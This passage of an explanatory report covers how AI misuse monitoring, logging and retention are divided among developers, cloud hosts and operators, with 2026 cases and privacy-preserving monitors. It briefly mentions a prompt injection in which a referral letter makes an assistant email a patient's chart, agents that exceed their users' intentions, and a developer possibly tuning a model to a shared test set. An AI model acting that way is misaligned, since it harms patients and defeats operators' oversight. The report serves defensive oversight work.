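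The division of work between host and developer can change quickly. In early June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described fully automated checks in which AWS did not store prompts or answers or let anyone read them, although it might share classifier statistics with developers. That month, Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived on Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers using them had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. AWS's *Data retention* said that Bedrock would block requests from customers who had not chosen the setting that allows this.

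By October, the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a different arrangement, in which AWS stores Fable 5 traffic, scans it for abuse and does not share the stored text with Anthropic. AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag. At least in that edition, the review of suspicious Fable 5 requests had moved from the developer to the host in about four months.

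Using Claude through Bedrock keeps a hospital's notes away from Anthropic, but it also splits the evidence of misuse between Anthropic and AWS. AWS can link suspicious accounts on Bedrock, but if an attacker sends half the requests through Bedrock and half through Anthropic's own interface, each company sees only half the pattern.

The terms also differ between models and hosts. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, and it mentions no routine human review. Under its 2025 terms for OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft also did not share prompts with OpenAI, but its employees could review flagged prompts unless the customer was approved to opt out. Changing hosts does not always change the terms. Anthropic applied its new retention rules for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to zero-retention customers on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. An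 operator therefore needs to check the terms for its particular model and host, and check again before adopting a new model.

AWS makes customers responsible for what they and their users enter and for what the model generates. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* adds that AWS handles incidents in the service itself, while customers share responsibility for securing their own use of it. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the address on the account to ask for information, and it may suspend access if nobody replies. If a hospital's account still lists a contractor who has left, the hospital could miss that email and lose access to its assistant.

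All these terms concern misuse and security, so a hospital that also wants the host or developer to watch for wrong answers will probably have to negotiate that separately.

### An open-weight model on the operator's machines

An operator that downloads a model and runs it, as the Brussels hospital does with Qwen3-235B, can see everything the model does. It can record inputs and outputs, run probes on activations, scan the weights for backdoors and match answers with diagnoses. It can also compute a hash of the model file each day. If the hash stays the same, nobody has altered the weights, and any change in behaviour must come from the inputs, settings or surrounding hardware and software.

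Storing all the activations would be impractical. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, each producing 4,096 activations per token. At two bytes each, that is about 0.77 megabytes per token, or 7.7 gigabytes for a chart of 10,000 tokens. The hospital would have to compute a probe's score during the request and then discard the activations.

The developer of an open-weight model normally sees none of this use, so it cannot compare the hospital's traffic with an attack on a bank. It also cannot force an update on either. Participants in the NIST workshops called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If researchers found a backdoor in such a model, the developer might have no list of the hospitals to warn, so each operator would have to follow the developer's announcements.

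### An isolated or classified network

An isolated network can run an open-weight model or a closed model that its developer has supplied for a restricted government cloud. The operator and any cleared staff of the cloud host control the logs. The developer normally sees no prompts, activations or outcomes.

People also have to carry examples of new attacks in across the gap and reports of failures out, and those reports may be classified. The developer can read a test set of invented cases, but the scores of an agency's system on it may still be secret if they reveal what the system does badly.

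The US defence department, now called the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. In February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that his company, Anthropic, had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic presented a supply-chain risk. According to an April order by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, the cause was Anthropic's refusal to authorise by contract the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare.

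Anthropic defended itself partly by saying that it could see little of how its models were used. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a court declaration in which Ramasamy, for Anthropic, said that its staff cannot log into a department system to modify or disable a model during an operation. He added that Anthropic cannot read military users' prompts and can provide updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes a later filing in which the company told the appeals court that it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" after deployment, and that the department could test models beforehand.

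The government held that the armed forces must control any technology they build into their systems. According to *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the department referred Fox News to a post by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general. He wrote that the military needed full access to Anthropic's models if its sensitive systems included them, and that operational control belonged to the president and the department.

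OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department in late February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that OpenAI will serve its models only from the cloud, run its own safety software and have security-cleared staff "in the loop". The company ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and says the arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody uses its models for these purposes. It argues that other laboratories have relied mainly on usage policies in national security work.

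OpenAI has a point about enforcement, because if Anthropic cannot see prompts, it cannot check whether a customer is keeping to its rules and must rely on the contract and the model's own refusals. But OpenAI's statement, published the day after it reached the agreement, describes a plan and does not specify which prompts its staff may read. Even full access might not be enough, since an analyst's request for connections between names on a list might look the same whether the analyst is tracking foreign agents or US citizens.

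The courts reached different results under different laws. In August, a California judge struck down one designation of Anthropic, ruling that it violated the company's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other 2–1. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

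The law firm summary *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that by the September ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A developer can therefore influence a system it cannot observe. Testing each update before installing it reduces this risk but does not remove it.

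OpenAI's arrangement gives it more ongoing influence, because it can change what the system refuses to do by updating its classifiers. The department accepted this from OpenAI, which suggests that the terms of permitted use mattered more than technical control. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", subject to stated limits.

### Who can detect what

The table shows the usual position. A contract can give a party more or less access than this.

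| | Developer's interface | Cloud host | Open weights, run by operator | Isolated network, closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Operator and developer | Operator and host; developer only if the terms allow | Operator | Operator and any cleared host; developer only through cleared staff |
| Activations | Developer | Host | Operator | Whoever runs the servers |
| Patterns across customers | Developer | Host, among its own customers | Nobody | Nobody outside the network |
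| Real outcomes | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Detecting lost accuracy | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Detecting a backdoor | Developer | Developer before supply, host during use | Operator | Developer before supply, whoever runs the servers during use |
| Detecting poisoned documents | Mainly operator | Mainly operator | Operator | Operator |
| Detecting misuse across organisations | Developer | Host, in part | Nobody | Nobody outside the network |

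The developer or host can compare thousands of customers but seldom learns whether an answer was right. The operator knows its patients, staff and outcomes, but it cannot inspect the internals of a rented model or see what is happening at other hospitals.

Suppose experts at each of 20 hospitals check 1,000 summaries a month and normally find five with a wrong dose. After a model update, each hospital finds ten. At a single hospital, chance would produce ten or more errors about one month in 31, so its staff might reasonably wait for another month's results. The 20 hospitals together would find 200 errors instead of 100, which chance would almost never produce. The developer could recognise the failure within a month, but only if the hospitals sent it their counts.

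Complaints are a poor substitute for those counts. Even if the model has not changed, there is about a 48% chance that at least one of the 20 hospitals will find ten or more errors in a given month. A developer that hears only from the worst-affected hospital cannot tell whether the model has failed or the hospital has had bad luck, so the developer also needs the counts from hospitals where nothing unusual happened.

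### Questions the NIST workshops left open

Rao and colleagues report that participants had not settled who should monitor, who should repair a fault or what each party should tell the others. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Others asked how to reduce the burden on end users, and how to let outside evaluators test a system continuously when most of their evaluations are one-off.

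Responsibility for repair is easier to assign, because only the party that controls a component can change it. A hospital can delete a poisoned letter, a host can correct a server setting and a developer can retrain a model. It is harder to decide which component failed when each party has only some of the records.

Participants also asked when information should pass up the supply chain to the developer and when it should pass down to the operator. One did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and prompt injection can be both. If instructions in a referral letter make an assistant email a patient's chart to a stranger, the hospital might report it to the developer's safety team, the security contact at the company that built the assistant, or both. The clinic whose account sent the letter may also need a warning.

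Other obstacles are legal and commercial. Rao and colleagues cite Pratt and Tanjaya, who argue that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also block sharing. Participants added that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that developers may not build monitoring tools unless customers will pay for them.

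### A workable division of tasks

The following division combines evidence from this and earlier sections, and no law or standard prescribes it as a whole. If a cloud host runs the model, the contract should specify whether the host or the developer does each task in the last column.

| Problem | Operator | Developer or host |
|---|---|---|
| Lost accuracy | Has experts check a random sample and sends monthly counts of answers checked and errors found | Combines the counts and warns operators of a shared fault |
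| Changes to the model | Runs a fixed test set on a schedule and after every notice | Gives notice and keeps the old version available for comparison |
| Poisoning | Controls who can write to the retrieval store and keeps dated copies | Checks training data and tells operators which versions a backdoor affects |
| Misuse | Compares requests with users' jobs and looks for stolen credentials | Looks for patterns across accounts and sends the operator the times and request numbers |
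| Incidents | Limits use, falls back to people and preserves its logs | Preserves the matching server records and investigates the cause |

Each party should name a contact and a deputy for security, and another pair for quality. Someone should be reachable at any hour for urgent warnings. A public inbox is too slow, as the Medicare case showed. The parties should send a test message every few months.

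The software should give each request a random number that both the hospital and the developer record. The hospital can then report that the answer to request 48213 was wrong, and the developer can find the model version and server that produced it, without either side sending the patient's notes. This works only while both keep their records, so the contract should set the same minimum retention period for both.

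The operator and developer can agree on a shared test set of invented cases with known answers, but the operator should keep some cases private. Suppose a model gets 143 of 150 shared cases right but only 40 of 50 private ones. If the two groups are equally difficult, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer may have tuned the model to the shared cases. Several small clinics could pay for one test set together, since few could afford their own.

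The developer's notice of model changes should cover new weights, system prompts, safety filters, numerical precision and serving software. Thirty days' notice would usually give a hospital time to run its tests and have experts read the failures. Urgent security fixes cannot wait that long, so the developer should announce them on the day it makes them and explain how to report problems.

On an isolated network, the operator has to do most of the work in both columns. It should install each update on a separate test system first, keep the previous version, and agree in advance on what it may send back to the developer. With an open-weight model, the operator may have no contract or contact with the developer. An operator that cannot do the developer's tasks itself should pay another company to do them before it puts the model into use.

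## Limits on who may read customer data

A hospital can send a developer counts of errors and requests without revealing anything about a patient. Finding out why an answer was wrong or a request looked suspicious usually requires examining the text itself. Software can scan the text as it passes through, the developer or cloud host can store it, and a person can read it. Confidentiality rules may allow one of these and forbid another.

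### Personal data in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats almost any use of personal data, including storage, as processing. A classifier that scans a prompt containing the patient's data is therefore processing that data, even if it keeps nothing. The hospital is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. The developer is normally its processor, which may act only on the hospital's documented instructions.

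Scanning to keep the hospital's service secure fits the developer's role as a processor fairly well, but scanning to enforce the developer's own usage policy fits less well. A processor that decides for itself why to use the data becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis and, for health data, one of a short list of exceptions. The hospital can reduce the problem by instructing the developer, in the contract, to scan for misuse. If the developer alone chooses what to look for, a regulator might still question whether it is acting only as a processor.

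Storage is harder to justify than scanning. Under the GDPR, a company may hold only the data its stated purpose requires, and only for as long as needed. A developer that keeps every prompt for 30 days to find the few that belong to an attack has to explain why it needs all of them, and for that long. The processor must also bind its reviewers to confidentiality before they read any prompts. If the reviewers work for a company outside the EU, their access can count as an international transfer, which has its own rules.

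### Patient records in the United States

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital share patient records with a business associate, a company that handles them on the hospital's behalf, under a contract that limits what the company may do. Federal guidance treats a cloud company as a business associate, with the legal duties that brings, even if it only stores encrypted records and has no key.

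Whether automated scanning is allowed depends mainly on the contract. HIPAA allows the contract to let a business associate use records for its own management and legal duties. It is less clear that this covers searching for attack patterns across many hospitals, so the contract should address such searches. Human review also has to satisfy the "minimum necessary" rule. A reviewer deciding whether a question about a lethal opioid dose came from a pharmacist or someone planning a poisoning seldom needs the patient's name. If someone reads records without permission, the hospital may have to notify the patients.

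HIPAA does not require zero data retention. OpenAI lets customers who have signed its healthcare agreement process patient data under some arrangements that involve storage. The agreement does not cover live web search, so a hospital that complies with HIPAA when its assistant summarizes a chart could still breach it when the assistant searches the web.

### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets clients keep confidential discussions with their lawyers out of court. A client can lose the privilege by disclosing a discussion to outsiders, but normally keeps it if the discussion is shared with people who help the lawyer, such as a translator.

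In 2008 the New York State Bar Association's ethics committee concluded that lawyers could use email services that scanned messages to place advertisements, as long as no other person read the messages. This supports treating automated scanning and human review differently, but the committee was interpreting lawyers' professional duties and had no authority over how courts apply privilege.

Retention terms can matter in court. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a criminal defendant could not claim privilege for documents he had created with a consumer version of Claude. One reason was that he had not been communicating with a lawyer. Another was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect the conversations and disclose them to others, including government authorities. A law firm with a confidential business contract is in a much stronger position, but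 if the contract lets the developer's staff read flagged prompts, the firm's opponents gain an argument against privilege.

### Bank confidentiality

US privacy law generally lets a bank share customers' data with companies that work for it, as long as they use it only for that work. Some documents have stricter rules. A bank that reports a suspicious customer to the authorities must not reveal the report to outsiders, and the findings of a bank examination belong to the regulator, which sets the conditions for sharing them. A bank that advises on an unannounced merger must also control who knows about it.

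Human review worries banks most because, as the merger example shows, a reviewer could buy shares based on what they read, which a classifier cannot do. Storage matters because it increases the number of people who might gain access later. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group spent months discussing with Anthropic who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what data automated review could access, and when, if ever, a person could look at it.

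### Classified material

A person may read US classified information only with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. The computer system also needs approval for the information's level of classification before any software on it may scan or store the information.

A log of a secret prompt is also secret. An alert may be too, if it reveals what an analyst was asking about. A security clearance alone does not entitle a developer's engineer to browse the logs, even under an arrangement such as OpenAI's with the Department of War.

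### What the developers keep

The table shows the main arrangements for business customers.

| Arrangement | Text that the developer stores | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Prompts and responses in abuse logs, up to 30 days | Authorised staff and contractors |
| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | None in abuse logs, with rare exceptions for images and files; some features still store data | Nobody, apart from those exceptions |
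| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | As above, and OpenAI also switches off optional storage of responses | Nobody, apart from those exceptions |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Text that classifiers flag as a possible violation | OpenAI reviewers |
| Anthropic, ordinary business terms | Prompts and responses, normally up to 30 days | Approved staff, mainly after a flag |
| Anthropic, June 2026 rule for its most capable models | All prompts and responses, for 30 days | A small set of approved reviewers, mainly after a flag |

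All of these have exceptions. OpenAI may keep its default logs for longer than 30 days if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic's general business terms have allowed it to keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A score contains no text, but a seven-year record that someone using a hospital's account asked about nerve agents could still be sensitive.

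Zero Data Retention covers only certain features of OpenAI's interface. If a hospital with Zero Data Retention uploads a chart through the separate file-storage feature, OpenAI keeps the file until someone deletes it. The arrangement doesn't cover fine-tuning or batch jobs either. OpenAI may also store encrypted intermediate results on its servers for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts. An operator should check every feature its software uses before relying on the setting.

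OpenAI also scans every uploaded image for child sexual abuse material. If the classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, whatever retention arrangement the customer has. US law requires online services to report such material once they know about it, so the exception is easy to defend. But a children's hospital that uploads photographs of burns or genital rashes could trigger a false alarm, and someone at OpenAI would then see the patient's photograph. The hospital should decide in advance which photographs its staff may upload.

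Safety Retention can override a customer's earlier agreement. OpenAI may withdraw Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a particular customer for particular models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises advance written notice. A law firm that cannot accept human review would then have to stop using those models, so it needs an alternative ready.

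Anthropic's rule for its most capable models includes stronger controls on access. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. Reviewers must use a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and cannot alter or suppress the record of their access. Customers can also add their own encryption keys. These controls reduce the risk of casual snooping, but they do not help a bank whose rules bar outside reviewers from seeing the material.

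### The 2026 dispute over retention

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and covered Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later models the company considered similarly capable. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. To use these models, businesses with zero data retention had to accept storage in the part of their account that used them.

Anthropic said it needed the rule to detect attacks spread over many requests. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", but still called retention essential. Its willingness to accept that risk makes its stated motive more believable.

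The need to store some data does not show that it must be kept for 30 days, and Help Net Security notes that Anthropic never claimed it did. In the earlier example of adding up weak evidence, 30 suspicious requests raised the probability of misuse to 95%. An attacker who spread those requests evenly over 60 days would make only about 15 in any 30-day window, and the probability of misuse would then be about 4%. A longer window would catch more attackers who spread out their requests, but it would also expose more confidential text.

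Many regulated customers accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. The Stack quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that these customers "found it difficult to use models with data retention". Storage would have made Anthropic another holder of their confidential data, so a bank would have had to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy its internal rules. Help Net Security adds that these customers did not object to review itself, only to review by Anthropic's staff. Their own staff already had permission and training to read privileged documents or drug safety reports, but Anthropic's staff did not.

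Some companies were more worried about their intellectual property. On 14 September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relayed a report by The Information that large customers had limited which models their employees could use and for what, because they feared that developers would train on their data. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they do not do this by default under business contracts, and Anthropic had promised to use the retained text only for safety. The fear was therefore more about trust in the developers than about the wording of the rule.

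OpenAI added competitive pressure on 19 August by previewing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests while preserving zero data retention. OpenAI agreed that a monitor needs context over time, so the two companies differed mainly over who should hold the data.

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that eligible customers would get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system reached them. Anthropic had already declined to apply the June rule to its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

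Under the interim arrangement, Anthropic accepted a monitoring gap of about 12 weeks or more for eligible customers in order to keep their business. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention was essential. Anthropic might answer that large, identified companies are less likely than unknown customers to misuse a model. That is reasonable for deliberate misuse by the customer, but Anthropic had also warned about attackers who steal business customers' credentials.

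An early version of the new system arrived on 23 November. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz reports that enterprise customers of the Mythos and Fable models must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but can now do so in their own storage. The September change left the June rule in place for non-enterprise customers, according to Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed*. These customers could include a small clinic or a two-person law firm.

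### When a court wants the logs

A stored prompt can also reach people whom neither the developer nor the customer chose. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers in the case wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles and feared that deletion would destroy the evidence.

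The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, and it overrode the 30-day retention limit for ordinary API customers. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy promises, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. OpenAI told customers that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with Zero Data Retention.

In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that released OpenAI from preserving most new logs after 26 September, but the company still had to keep what it had already saved. If a small clinic had sent a patient's details through the ordinary API in late May, expecting OpenAI to delete them within 30 days, OpenAI would still have had them in October.

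The publishers also wanted to read some of the conversations. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names protects most people, but a conversation about a rare disease in a small town could still identify a patient.

Zero data retention spared its users from this order, a considerable advantage over a promise to delete data later. Customer-controlled storage offers less protection, because a court can order the hospital to hand over its logs. But the hospital would receive the demand itself and could argue for its patients' privacy, instead of relying on a developer that has its own case to defend.

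### Two million prompts with fake secrets

Stored logs attract thieves as well as litigants. If a hospital sends 10,000 requests a day and the developer keeps each one for 30 days, an intruder who copies the logs once gets about 300,000 requests. If the developer doesn't store requests, the intruder has to stay in the system and copy them as they arrive. A study by the security company Dragos found evidence that intruders do this too.

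*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes planting canaries, which are fake secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, in two million AI prompts. Moore's team used unique web addresses and fake keys to Amazon cloud accounts, and sent each one in one request to one provider between July and November 2026. If someone later opened the address or tried the key, the team knew which prompt had leaked and by which route.

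The canaries revealed breaches at at least three companies that host models. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that in the worst breach, intruders stole a couple of hundred keys, tested some within hours and used them to make tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services. Real customers' prompts had passed through the same systems, so the intruders almost certainly copied those too. McDaniel (2026), who works for a company that sells protection against such leaks, writes in *Dragos Canary Study* that none of the hosts knew about the breaches until the researchers told them.

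UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that a host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model processed them, which suggested to Moore that the intruders were copying traffic at the entrance to the system. A promise to delete prompts after processing would not prevent this copying.

The team also found leaks without a break-in. It sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and checked which routes led to later use of the secrets. Some resellers could read and keep prompts with ordinary logging tools. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July through October. The figure was about two thirds for requests marked for zero data retention or no data collection, so the setting made no visible difference. Some of these requests had gone to American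 hosts that resold the laboratory's models.

Software might open a link in a prompt while preparing an answer and then delete the prompt, so a visit to the link does not always prove that the prompt was stored. A visit days later is much stronger evidence, and Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports such visits for requests marked zero retention. In another case, someone in China opened a link 24 days after it was sent.

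As Techno-Science points out, the study does not show that every AI company leaks prompts. It also does not show that the routes without alerts are safe, because a thief who reads a prompt without using its canary would not be detected. McDaniel puts the number of routes at about 2,000, which works out to an average of roughly 1,000 prompts per route. If none of the 1,000 canaries on a route is triggered, up to about 0.3% of that route's prompts could still be leaking to someone who would use the canaries.

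OpenRouter, the gateway to many model hosts, announced its response on 22 November. It removed three hosts and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints until they pass new checks, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and it planned to adopt the canary method for continuous testing. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that OpenRouter withdrew some of the labels only as a precaution and that neither company has named the three hosts. Losing the label therefore does not confirm that an endpoint committed a violation, and customers cannot tell from the announcement whether a particular host was breached.

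For sensitive work, Moore recommends running a model in-house or, failing that, buying directly from a major provider. A hospital that has to use a gateway can at least choose the host rather than let the gateway pick one. Software that removes passwords and keys from prompts is also worthwhile, although it will not recognise a confidential diagnosis.

A hospital can also use canaries by putting a fake key and a unique web address in the invented charts of its fixed test set. Unlike most of the detectors described so far, a canary key causes almost no false alarms, because nobody has an innocent reason to try it. Web addresses are less reliable because security software often opens links automatically to check them. After a visit, the hospital should first check whether its own tools opened the link.

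## Monitoring without provider staff reading customer data

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a system that searches business customers' requests for signs of misuse without letting its own employees read them. Both systems are a response to the dispute over Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. Software still reads the text and somebody still has to store it, but customers can now store it themselves. The developer learns only that the software has flagged possible misuse.

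### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. The system looks for misuse that shows only across several requests, and for agents that keep working after a user tells them to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* repeats OpenAI's example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

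In the version that preserves zero data retention, a hospital's request goes through these steps:

1. The hospital's software sends a prompt to OpenAI, whose existing safety systems check that exchange by itself.
2. The prompt and answer go into encrypted storage that the hospital controls. OpenAI requires customers to set up this storage before they can use the system.
3. Automated software analyses related requests together.
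4. If the software finds a risk, the hospital receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The hospital can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, send OpenAI the relevant text.

OpenAI began the rollout in September and has since published a technical white paper and a setup guide. In late November, only a small group of companies had access, and OpenAI had set no date for a wider release, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

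OpenAI also uses the name for an arrangement that does retain data. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps customers' text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. It excludes the logs from human review unless the law requires otherwise. It may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated checks. If the sample were one request in ten, an attack spread over 30 requests that each looked harmless would leave only about three in the logs.

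If OpenAI holds the keys to a customer's encrypted logs, a court could order it to produce readable text. In August OpenAI said it was developing storage on its own servers with keys that only the customer would control. In its current terms for Private Retention, it describes the logs as encrypted but does not say who holds the keys, so a customer should ask.

A customer may not be able to choose between the two versions. As with Safety Retention, OpenAI can impose Private Retention on a particular customer for particular models after written notice, but the terms do not limit Private Retention to cases of severe risk.

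### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system is in public beta for eligible customers. More than 100 customers helped to design it, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It works like this:

1. Anthropic's existing safeguards check each request as before.
2. Software writes an encrypted record to the customer's own cloud account and promptly deletes the temporary copy. For the Fable and Mythos models, the customer must keep these records for 30 days.
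3. Monitoring software analyses a rolling window of the traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for signs of stolen credentials and for agents that go beyond their users' intentions. Metz reports that it makes "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data.
4. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists the contents as harm categories, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses.
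5. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic, which also receives an alert but cannot open the text behind it.

The last step, reviewing the flagged transcripts, could cause trouble. Abdullahi reports that the customer's team does this, but Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's documentation, reports that the customer's staff cannot directly read the protected records in their storage. Both accounts can be true if the team looks up the transcript numbers in separate logs of its own. A hospital that kept no such logs because it thought the protected copy was enough would receive an alert about text that none of its staff could read. Anthropic may seal the records because they can include Claude's reasoning, which it normally shows to users only as a summary to make copying harder.

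Pogorelec reports that on Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud host, rather than Anthropic, runs the safeguards, and the entire data flow stays in the host's environment. Microsoft Foundry was due to adopt the same arrangement. A bank that already keeps its records with Amazon would therefore not have to approve another company to hold them.

The protection does not cover every feature. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the service rejects batch jobs and does not run Anthropic's managed agents for customers under this arrangement. It does not reliably block other features that the protection excludes, such as separate file storage. A customer that supplies its own encryption key also loses structured outputs on the most capable models. This feature makes answers follow a fixed data format, which software that copies answers into a form might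 need.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are also separate options, so a law firm that moves its logs into its own account does not thereby exclude Anthropic's reviewers. Anthropic still reserves the right to keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place". The clause does not mention Enterprise Frontier Safeguards by name, and keeping flagged text would contradict the promise that no copy remains with the company. Before signing, a customer should get written clarification of whether the clause applies to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

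Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the cloud host bills the customer for storing, reading and writing the data. At 10,000 requests a day and 40 kilobytes per request, 30 days of text take up about 12 gigabytes. Storing that much typically costs less than a dollar a month, far less than paying the staff who investigate the alerts.

### The arrangements compared

| | OpenAI, zero data retention | OpenAI, Private Retention | Anthropic, all options chosen |
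|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Customer's | OpenAI's | Customer's cloud account |
| Keys to stored text | Customer | Not named in the terms | Customer, although its staff cannot directly read the records |
| Who is alerted | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | OpenAI's automated systems flag the content; the terms describe no separate alert | Customer gets a Safety Case; Anthropic gets an alert without text |
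| Who can enforce | OpenAI; customer can appeal | OpenAI | Customer decides how to respond; Anthropic's general terms also let it suspend accounts |
| Human access at the developer | None, unless the customer shares text | None, unless the law requires it | None |
| Main exceptions | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material; features that store data | The same images; legal requirements | Features that store data; unclear clause on flagged text |
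| Optional parts | Sharing text for an appeal or investigation | OpenAI may impose the arrangement | Storage, keys and fully automated review, each chosen separately |

Neither system looks for lost accuracy, so the operator still needs its fixed test prompts and expert reviews.

### Summaries with a minimum group size

A developer may also want to discover kinds of misuse that it has not thought to look for. Anthropic built a tool for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. It gives staff an overview of many conversations without requiring them to read any:

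1. A language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and the software discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. Another model checks the descriptions for private information before staff see them.

Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy when tested on invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew. Anthropic also used it to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although the individual conversations did not look harmful.

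The minimum group size protects people whose situation is unusual. If the minimum were 50 accounts, three doctors asking about one patient's rare disease would not appear in the overview. Counting conversations alone would not be enough, because one doctor could have 50 conversations about the same patient. Even 50 accounts could belong to one hospital where everybody is discussing a famous patient, so counting organisations would be safer for business customers.

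But the rule that keeps a single patient out of Clio's results also keeps out a lone attacker. Clio suits large patterns such as spam, and a developer that wants to catch a thief using a single stolen key needs a monitor that examines individual accounts. The privacy of each summary also depends on a language model following its instructions, which it will sometimes fail to do. Anthropic excluded organisations with zero-retention agreements when it introduced Clio, so the tool did not solve the problem that the 2026 systems address.

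### What customer-held keys protect

A customer that holds its own encryption key can require software to request permission each time it reads the stored text. The key service records every request, and the customer can withdraw permission. Without the key, a thief who copies the encrypted files cannot read them, and a developer cannot give a court readable text.

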